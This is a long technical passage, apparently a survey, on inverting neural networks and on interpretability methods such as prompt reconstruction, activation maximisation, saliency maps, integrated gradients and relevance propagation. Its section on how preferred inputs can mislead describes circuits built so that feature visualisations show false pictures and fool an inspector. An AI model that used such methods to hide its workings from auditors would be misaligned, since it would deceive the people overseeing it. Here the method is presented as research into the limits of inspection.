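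Text alone is much weaker evidence of the exact prompt. If the answer is "Bogotá", the prompt may have asked for the capital of Colombia, but there are many ways to word that question. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) describes a method that reconstructs a hidden prompt from many ordinary answers to it, often with a similar meaning but different wording. When Skapars and colleagues gave SODA 25 tokens of text instead of one full list of scores, its success rate on random prompts to TinyStories-33M fell from 79.5% to 3.6%.

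In *PTP* (July 2026), Suhail, Naidu and colleagues introduced previous-token prediction, a method that needs just one text answer. They had the target model write a passage starting from each token in its vocabulary, reversed the passages, and trained a new language model on them from scratch. The new model learns to predict which token came before, so it can start from an answer and write backwards into the prompt. They also trained it on 400 real prompts with their answers, and they needed the target model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

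On 100 test prompts, their "exact match" score was 64.8 for the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, 35.1 for the base version and 17 for Llama 2 Chat. The score probably measures matching tokens, so it isn't comparable with Nazir and colleagues' 51%. It can't be the percentage of prompts recovered word for word, because each of those would have a token overlap of 100, and Qwen3 Chat's average overlap was 63.6, which is below its score of 64.8. The method can also generate several prompts that lead to similar answers. This helps find different ways to trigger an unwanted answer, but it also shows that the answer doesn't determine the prompt.

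### Why the hardness results still hold

The NP-hardness proofs concern a search that starts from the final output, whereas SIPIT starts from the hidden state at every position. This splits one search through V^T prompts into T searches through V tokens. SIPIT can also detect an impossible target quickly, because if no token reproduces the state at some position, no prompt produces that sequence of states.

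Inverting a language model without its intermediate states can also be hard. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any text of limited length, placed before a given question, makes a given transformer produce a chosen answer. This holds even if the transformer always picks its most probable next token. Like the proofs for ReLU networks, this one encodes 3-SAT puzzles and covers only the worst case.

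Injectivity doesn't make this search easier. Many prompts can produce the same answer even if each has its own hidden state, and a unique solution can still be hard to find. For ReLU networks, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that it can also be hard to decide whether all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie within a chosen distance of each other.

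### Why the recovered prompt does not explain the answer

Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as a foundation for studying how models work, because it means that a hidden state still contains the whole prompt even when a method can't find some part of it. But the presence of that part doesn't show that the model used it.

In one of their experiments, they added the same ending, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", to 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia. The three models they tested predicted "dog" every time, but the last-token states were all different. The smallest distance between any two was 3.5 in the last layer of Mistral-7B and 6.2 in that of Llama-3.1-8B.

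Given the states at every position, SIPIT could recover each of these prompts in full, including the Wikipedia passage. But it would return only a list of tokens, which doesn't show that the model's prediction depended on the words about the fox and would have been the same with any of the other 9,999 passages.

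## Searching for an input that produces a chosen output

SIPIT can recover an exact prompt because each position holds a token from a finite list. Pixels don't come from such a list, so researchers who study image networks usually search instead. They start from random noise or a blank image and use Williams's 1986 method of keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input by gradient steps. They also add an important penalty on images that look unrealistic.

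The search can have two goals. Activation maximisation looks for a preferred input x. Its objective is to

maximise a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the chosen unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less plausible, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Feature inversion starts from the internal state that a real image produced at some layer, and looks for an image that reproduces it. Its objective is to

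minimise ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where Φ₀ is the recorded state, Φ(x) is the state that x produces, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Feather and colleagues made most of their metamers this way, without the penalty.

The penalty expresses a prior, an assumption about what realistic inputs look like, and so restricts the search to plausible candidates. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (Wang, Valavanis and colleagues, 2025) describes the same combination of a fit and a penalty as a long-established way to solve inverse problems such as reconstructing a medical scan.

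### One step of the search

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic update, which multiplies the gradient by a small step size and adds the result to the current input. Suppose we want to maximise the weighted sum 2a − b + 0.5, with a penalty of (a² + b²)/2. We start from random values, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, which give a sum of 0.5. The gradient of the sum is 2 for a and −1 for b. Subtracting the penalty's gradient, 0.1 for a and 0.2 for b, leaves 1.9 and −1.2. With a step size of 0.1, a becomes 0.29 and b becomes 0.08, and the weighted sum rises to 1.0.

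If we repeat this step, the values approach a = 2 and b = −1, where the penalty exactly cancels the gradient. These are the unit's own weights, so the search has found its template. Without the penalty, the values would grow forever. Doubling it would give 1 and −0.5, because the penalty changes the size of the answer but not its direction, which the weights determine.

In a deep network the template changes with the image, so the search needs a new forward and backward pass at every step. The search normally ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. Which maximum it reaches depends on the starting point, the step size and the number of steps.

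### Early penalties and fooling images

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009 to examine hidden units in networks trained on unlabelled data. Their search used almost no penalty term. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to an ImageNet classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Starting from a blank image, they maximised a class score minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared pixel values. They used raw scores rather than probabilities because the search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. When they tried probabilities, the pictures were less distinct.

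The pictures contained recognisable parts such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often with several views of an object in one image. But a penalty on squared pixel values only discourages extreme brightness. It doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so faint noise is penalised no more than an equally faint drawing.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that a search can produce images very unlike real ones. Most of its tests used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm stored the best image found for each class, randomly changed one of them, and kept the new image for any class in which it scored higher than the stored one. On an MNIST classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, it took fewer than 50 rounds to produce, for every digit, images that looked like television static but that the network labelled as that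 digit with 99.99% confidence.

AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, was harder to fool with independent changes to pixels. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was about 22%, although the images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. The researchers then evolved small networks that draw regular patterns, and the median rose to 88% after 5,000 rounds. People wouldn't recognise most of these images, but many contained a real feature of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Gradient steps could also produce mostly unrecognisable images that reached 99.99% confidence.

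Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because a classifier learns how probable each label is for a given image, but not how probable the image itself is. It divides all possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to "baseball" is far larger than the part that contains photographs of baseballs. An unconstrained search can end anywhere in that region. The resulting image does raise the score, but it can be a poor guide to what the network uses when it classifies photographs.

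Training on the fooling images helped for ImageNet but not for MNIST. The researchers added the images to the training data as an extra class, retrained the MNIST classifier and evolved new images against it. After 15 rounds, the new images still reached 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88% to 12%. The retrained ImageNet network seems to have learned to detect the style of the pattern-drawing networks, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made by the same kind of network into the extra class.

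### Stronger priors

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, called total variation. Its simplest form adds up the squared differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. This form removes speckles but also blurs edges. Taking the square root at each pixel before adding keeps edges sharper but left isolated spikes in the images.

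"Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them" applied feature inversion to every layer of a network closely modelled on AlexNet, using 100 photographs. Reconstructions from the first few layers recovered nearly the whole photograph, and those from the later convolutional layers were still faithful but increasingly blurred. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers, in which every unit draws on the entire image, contained similar parts in a different arrangement. Even the final 1,000 scores preserved some recognisable elements, but a photograph of a flamingo was reconstructed as several flamingos or parts of them, in different positions and sizes. The late layers therefore retain more information about which parts are present than about where they are.

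These pictures depend on the strength of the penalty. For the final scores, the average mismatch was 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs' scores. A penalty one hundredth as strong reduced the mismatch to 5.3%, but the resulting images barely resembled photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the stronger penalty for the late layers because they wanted pictures that people could interpret.

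*Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise to the network's architecture. Pooling layers and convolutions that skip positions create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and the search adds these to the image at every step. One remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that tolerate small movements keep growing. For most of the article's pictures, the search took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. It also adjusted waves of brightness and colour instead of separate pixels, and scaled them to limit fine detail.

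A single clean picture can still be incomplete, because a unit may respond to several things. One picture in the article suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responded to this texture, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

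Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a trained generator network as the prior. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image, and the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels. Each step sends the code through the generator, feeds the resulting image to the classifier, and carries the gradient from the chosen unit back through both networks to the code. The search can therefore reach only images that the generator can produce. Many of the results looked almost like photographs.

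### The network's picture or the prior's

The search tends to return noise unless a prior constrains it. A picture found with a prior reflects both what the network responds to and what the prior allows, and the two can be hard to separate.

The example with two inputs shows how a prior can hide an input's effect. The search found a = 2 and b = −1, and the negative value of b correctly shows that b lowers the weighted sum. If a and b are neighbouring pixels and we add a smoothness penalty of (a − b)²/2, the best answer becomes a = 1 and b = 0. The picture no longer shows any effect of b, even though the network hasn't changed.

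A prior can also add content to the image that the unit may not respond to. Nguyen and colleagues argue in the 2016 paper that if an artificial picture for "lawn mower" contains grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass, whereas a photograph of a lawn mower would contain grass anyway. This argument is strongest when the search uses a weak prior, because a generator trained on photographs may have learned that lawn mowers and grass go together and could add the grass itself. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a general trade-off, in which stronger priors give more realistic images but bring back the misleading correlations found in photographs.

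Researchers can test for the prior's influence. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed large green areas in many of their reconstructions. Their prior was a penalty that treated all colours alike, and the green remained when they weakened the penalty. Green areas also appeared in reconstructions of ten more photographs that contained no green areas, so they attributed the green to the network.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their generator by training three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary images and 1,000 classes of altered ones. One classifier's altered images had their quarters shuffled, another's had swapped colour channels, and the third's were blurred. Although the generator had learned only from ordinary images, the preferred inputs for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail. The classifier can therefore override the generator's prior, at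 least for differences as large as these. The test doesn't rule out smaller contributions from the generator, such as the grass. The pictures got worse when the classifier's architecture differed from that of the network used to train the generator.

### Diffusion models as priors

Recent work uses diffusion models, which turn noise into a realistic image through many small denoising steps. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a method that searches for a text prompt while leaving both the diffusion model and the classifier unchanged. It follows gradients from the chosen units back through the generated image to the prompt, so it can find only images that a prompt can produce. Zhou, Luo and colleagues argued in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026) that this limit is too restrictive for patterns that are hard to put into words.

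They also object to searching only for the image that activates a unit most strongly, since such an extreme image may be unlike anything that normally activates it. Their method, EnergyDPS, samples realistic images, with a higher chance of drawing those that produce a high activation. It is designed to multiply each image's ordinary probability by e^(βs), where s is the activation and β sets the strength of the preference, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

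Suppose 90% of realistic images give an activation of 1 and 10% give an activation of 3. With β = 0, the samples have the same proportions. With β = 1, the higher-activation images make up about 45% of the samples, and with β = 2 about 86%. To draw the samples, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image at each denoising step, measures the activation it would produce, and nudges the image along the gradient.

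Zhou and colleagues tested this on a large convolutional version of DINOv3. Instead of single units, they used learned features, which are activation patterns found by a second trained model. For each of 100 features, four people and two AI models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set conveyed a shared idea, without knowing which method had produced the images. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for an activation maximisation method and 1.95 for a method that searches for prompts. All three methods produced similar activations, so weaker activation doesn't explain why EnergyDPS's images were clearer.

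Clear images may still be misleading. The raters had no photographs to compare with the generated images, and they didn't have to predict what would activate a feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may steer the results towards plausible scenes and miss unnatural patterns that the model uses. The method is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary activation maximisation.

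### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

If a preferred input explains a unit, people who see it should be able to predict the unit's behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using units from InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly. These images were either made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or taken from ImageNet. Participants then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly.

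In the main experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with natural ones, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with natural references. In a further experiment with 23 participants, people shown only one reference image scored 65% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was natural. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Choosing units known for their clear pictures made no significant difference.

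This task may favour photographs, because photographs used as references look like the test images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that should suit synthetic images better, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Supporters of synthetic images say that they isolate the cause of a unit's response, whereas a photograph of a dog always shows the eyes together with the face. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responds to eyes would choose the copy with the eyes uncovered.

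The study included 323 online participants and more than 12,000 trials. Synthetic references again helped, but they had no significant advantage over the alternatives.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 68% |
| Natural or other visualisations | 92% (natural) | 66% to 67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

People could reach 60% accuracy without reference images, presumably in part because a square over the main object is often the one that matters. The results cover only one network and synthetic images from 2017, so newer priors might do better. Still, the results show that a striking synthetic image can be less informative than a few photographs, which are much easier to find.

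### How a preferred input can mislead

A developer can also make the pictures show something false. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image from an activation maximisation search. For example, a unit that responds to feathers still does so when the input is a photograph, but during a search it passes on another unit's signal, so the picture shows a donut. The detector was right 99.49% of the time. When they replaced the pictures for every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

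Another of their methods needs no detector. Preferred inputs usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that switch on only at those levels. All 512 units of one layer in a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same preferred input, while the network's accuracy didn't change. A company that wanted to hide what its model does could therefore deceive an inspector who relied on preferred inputs.

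Few developers are likely to do this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared its activations for photographs of a class with its activations for that class's preferred input. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third. The preferred input for "cat" therefore raises the cat score largely through different processing from photographs of cats, which limits how much we can learn from it about how the network recognises cats.

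The researchers also proved that knowing a unit's strongest and weakest inputs isn't generally enough to predict its response to other inputs. This is true even for weighted sums such as 2a − b and a − 2b + 1, where a and b lie between 0 and 1. Both have a maximum of 2 at (1, 0) and a minimum of −1 at (0, 1), so a perfect search would return the same two inputs for both. But at (1, 1), 2a − b equals 1, which is closer to the maximum, while a − 2b + 1 equals 0, which is closer to the minimum.

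Synthetic images can still support useful guesses about what a unit responds to, although the proof rules out a guarantee that those guesses are right. Borowski's participants used such images to predict units' responses much better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using the images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as examining real images.

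### Searching for text

Gradient search is harder for text than for images because text is made of separate tokens. The search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but when it changes a token's embedding, the new embedding usually doesn't belong to any token. For interpretation, Zhou and colleagues regard images as harder than text because images don't come in separate units such as tokens.

In the toy model where a, b and c stand for 1, 2 and 3, a small step might change b from 2 to 2.1. The nearest token is still b, so rounding cancels the step. Switching to c changes the number by 1, and the gradient may not accurately predict the effect of such a large change. SODA postpones the problem by using mixtures of tokens, but the mixtures must eventually be replaced with real tokens.

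A search can instead use the gradient to rank real tokens and test the best candidates first, as SIPIT does. A ten-token prompt for GPT-2 Small has 502,560 possible single-token replacements, so ranking avoids most of the tests. But a search that only maximises a unit's activation tends to produce strings of unrelated tokens.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes evolutionary prompt optimisation, a method that searches for fluent prompts that produce a high activation. It uses the language model itself as the prior, subtracting a penalty from the activation when the model gives the text a low probability. The method keeps several prompts, each with a different weight on the penalty. It repeatedly replaces tokens in them and keeps the best result for each weight.

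Suppose one prompt gives an activation of 8 with a penalty of 9 for unnatural text, and a more natural prompt gives an activation of 5 with a penalty of 4. If half the penalty is subtracted from the activation, the totals are 3.5 and 3, so the first prompt scores higher. If the full penalty is subtracted, the totals are −1 and 1, so the second scores higher. Keeping both prompts shows how much activation is lost in exchange for fluency.

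The method can search for prompts that activate a unit, a combination of units or an output token. As with images, the prior affects which inputs it finds. With a strong preference for fluent text, the search could miss that a unit responds to garbled text, while with a weak one it could return a string of tokens that activates the unit but never occurs in ordinary use.

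## Sending a signal from the output back to one particular input

Explaining a decision about a particular input is easier in one respect than searching for an input, because the forward pass on that input determines which ReLU units are on, and so which template applies near it. A signal can then travel back from the output through those units.

A backwards query fails on the network that computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) because the templates of its two hidden units cancel. Knowing the input prevents this cancellation. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, only ReLU(a − b) is on in the forward pass, so the signal returns through that unit alone and arrives as 1 for a and −1 for b. This matches the network's behavior near this input, where raising a raises the output and raising b lowers it.

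For a saliency map, the signal sent back is the gradient. The map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, and therefore where a slight change would affect the chosen score most. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced these maps for deep image classifiers in their 2013 paper on activation maximisation. The maps are usually very noisy, so other researchers changed the rules for sending the signal back.

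### Three rules for passing a signal through a ReLU

The signal passes back through a weighted sum by way of the transposed weights. At a max-pooling layer, it normally goes to the position that supplied the largest value in the forward pass. The rules differ at the ReLU units:

- **The gradient** passes the signal if the unit was on in the forward pass, and otherwise replaces it with 0.
- **The deconvolutional network**, which Zeiler and Fergus used to visualise image classifiers, passes the signal if the signal itself is positive. It doesn't check whether the unit was on.
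- **Guided backpropagation**, from Springenberg and colleagues in 2014, requires both a unit that was on and a positive signal.

Suppose three units had weighted sums of 2, −1 and 3 in the forward pass, and the signals returning to them are −1, 4 and 5.

| Rule | Sum 2, signal −1 | Sum −1, signal 4 | Sum 3, signal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvolutional network | 0 | 4 | 5 |
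| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The signal of −1 means that a higher activation in that unit would lower the score. Only the gradient keeps this evidence against the class. The deconvolutional network also passes the 4 back through a unit that was off, even though a slight change in that unit's weighted sum would not affect the score. Neither alternative gives the true rate of change, but both produce much cleaner pictures, with recognisable outlines and textures.

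### Sharing out the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation sends back portions of the score instead of rates of change. Bach and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2015. It gives the chosen output unit a relevance equal to its score, then divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. The division follows a conservation rule, so every layer's relevances add up to the same total. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes relevance as "neither created nor destroyed" on its way to the input.

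In the basic version, each input to a unit receives a share of the unit's relevance proportional to its contribution to the weighted sum. If the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 2 and −1, the contributions are 4 and −1, which sum to 3. A relevance of 3 then splits into 4 and −1. In networks made only of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, this version gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient.

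A popular variant, the z⁺ rule, divides the relevance among the positive contributions only, so the inputs would receive 3 and 0. Another variant lets the user choose separate weights for positive and negative contributions. With a weight of 2 for positive contributions and 1 for negative ones, the inputs would receive 6 and −3. The total is 3 in all these cases, so conservation alone doesn't determine how much each input should get.

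### Flat regions and integrated gradients

The gradient can miss an input that mattered, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map would show no effect of x, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

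Saturation also occurs in large networks. In Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, the same researchers describe a photograph that an image classifier labelled "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Multiplying every pixel by its gradient and adding up the results gave 0.000046. When they darkened the photograph towards black, the score stayed nearly flat until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original, and almost all of the drop in the score came after that.

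Their method, integrated gradients, therefore collects gradients all the way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The attribution to input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In words, this is the change in the input multiplied by the average gradient along a straight line. For f(x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

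The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral by averaging over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value.

The answer depends on the baseline. If the baseline for f(x) is 1 instead of 0, the whole line lies in the flat region and x gets an attribution of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for object recognition. But an input that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of 0. With a blank page as the baseline, integrated gradients could not assign any importance to the empty regions that Rashid thought his network used to recognise an 8.

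Integrated gradients also have an advantage over relevance propagation because they depend only on the function a network computes. Two networks that always give the same output therefore get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues compared two such networks, which compute ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b)) and ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b)). For a = 3 and b = 1, both output 1. With a baseline of a = 0 and b = 0, integrated gradients give 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in both networks. Relevance propagation, if it gives no share to the constants, assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second.

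The method has helped find real faults in networks. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question. They also found a flaw in the architecture of a chemistry network after seeing that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions.

### Sharp pictures that reconstruct the image

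The clean pictures from deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation depend little on which unit the signal starts from, so they are weak evidence of what that unit detected. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the forward pass on an image fixed and started the signal from the most active unit, a randomly chosen unit, or a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially when the signal started in a deep layer.

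Most of the content came from the forward pass's records of which ReLU units were on and which positions supplied the maximum values in each pooling layer. The backward ReLU then sharpened the edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare these records to the phase of a Fourier transform, which encodes where patterns lie rather than how strong they are. An image rebuilt from the correct phase and random strengths still has recognisable outlines.

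The pictures can still show where the main object is. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them as a starting point for a standard program that separates objects from backgrounds, and tested the results on 4,276 photographs with hand-marked objects. With AlexNet, the overlap with the correct regions was 57% for the gradient and 56% for a combined rule similar to guided backpropagation. The deconvolutional network reached 48%, hardly better than the 46% for a fixed blob in the middle of the image.

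Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation can approximately reproduce the input even in an untrained network. Their basic case is a network with random weights and one convolutional layer that has enough filters (small sets of weights).

Suppose a patch has two pixels, (1, 0), and there are four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a positive sum for this patch, so only they are on. Adding them gives (2, 0), which is the same patch, but brighter. With many random filters, the average of those that are on resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation adds them with positive weights only, so the patch reappears whichever class the signal came from. The gradient uses weights of both signs, so the filters largely cancel and leave noise.

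For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand filters are enough for a fairly accurate reconstruction. A deconvolutional network produces noise in the basic case. Adding max pooling makes it behave much like guided backpropagation, because pooling tends to select units that were active. The match is never perfect, which may explain the odd textures in the network's pictures.

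Trained networks don't have random weights, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. Many of their first-layer filters detect edges, and patches without edges tend to disappear from the picture, which then looks like a line drawing of the photograph. In VGG-16, a trained image classifier, Nie and colleagues found that changing the class left pictures from the two sharper methods almost the same but changed the gradient greatly. Mahendran and Vedaldi had seen little change even in the gradient when they swapped units in AlexNet's deep layers, so the evidence against the sharper methods is more consistent than the evidence about the gradient.

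### Randomising the network

A picture that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on trained image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomising the weights one layer or block at a time, starting at the output. The gradient changed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark important regions. Guided backpropagation did not change, no matter how many layers they randomised.

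The integrated gradients maps still looked like the original after several blocks had been given random weights, and the outline of a bird remained visible. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately when the researchers kept the signs, and stayed high when they ignored them. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between input and baseline, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradients are. A viewer who sees only the map's brightness can't tell the trained network from the randomized one.

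In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as positive evidence, as if the network had learned to recognise the digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the original sanity checks depend on the images. In a photograph with one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object, even when the network is random. The paper describes tests on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where the training task determined which one mattered. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. These findings weaken the case for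 preferring the gradient because of the original checks, but they don't make a map of a single-object photograph any more informative about the decision.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such maps represent the information in the input that the network used, rather than a score for each pixel. That would explain why the maps look like parts of the image, but readers could then no longer assume that a brighter pixel is more important.

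### Why relevance can forget the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several forms of relevance propagation also fail the randomisation test, and proved why for the z⁺ rule. The rule never sends back a negative number, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative shares. As more of these tables are multiplied together, the columns of the product become increasingly alike.

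Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. One class starts with relevances of (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer these become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and after three layers (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). The total for each class is still 1, as the conservation rule requires, but the two classes now have almost the same map.

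In VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical. Allowing some negative relevance did not prevent this convergence at the common setting, with weights of 2 and 1. Much larger weights prevented it but gave noisy maps. The basic proportional rule doesn't converge, because it is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input.

PatternNet, which attempts to extend the correction of Haufe and colleagues to deep networks, has the same problem. It replaces each unit's weights with the matching pattern. Many patterns in a layer point towards the direction in which the data vary most, so multiplying them through the layers tends to produce a single picture. Of the modified methods Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem. DeepLIFT sends back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance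 affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Integrated gradients don't lose the class in this way, but their completeness causes another problem. People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the input would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference can be no better than guessing.

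Two models with a single input, x, illustrate this. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The second model's output also starts at 0, but it climbs to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1, where it is still falling. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both models, even though a small increase in x from 1 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

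The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, both qualify. For any such method, any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both that value and that behaviour. A test that looks only at the attribution therefore can't reliably distinguish two kinds of local behaviour. Its guaranteed probabilities of being right about each kind add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

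The result has a definite scope:

- The models under consideration must be varied enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions, as those of ordinary ReLU networks are. If the model is known to be linear, attribution works.
- The baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The guarantee concerns the worst case over all such models. It doesn't imply that most attributions for trained networks are wrong.
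- The plain gradient escapes the theorem because it isn't complete. It can reliably detect whether a sufficiently small change in an input matters, but it has no such guarantee for larger changes.

Trained networks might not be as bad as the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested how well each method could predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images, where the features were single pixels.

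An alternative is to run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For example, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect of ten watermark pixels on an output more than 90% of the time, without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the inputs do.

Later work has mostly extended the negative result or narrowed its meaning. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for relying on complex functions and offering little guidance on what to do instead. It proves that attributing an output to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, but that attributing it to groups of features can succeed. This is encouraging for images, where neighbouring pixels rarely mean much on their own.

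*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) covers rankings of features that carry nearly the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features of such a pair. If retraining switches the model from one feature to the other, a faithful ranking has to change too. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the two models, unless it leaves the two features unranked. The core of the proof has been checked by computer in Lean.

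*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to unreported choices, such as the baseline, and argues that people often use a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. The theorem supports that view. In the example, an attribution of 1 correctly accounts for the difference between the input and the baseline, and is wrong only if someone uses it to predict the effect of a small further change to the input.

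### Relevance in transformers

Language models need additional rules because transformers contain steps that older image classifiers don't. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) identifies two such steps, products and normalisation.

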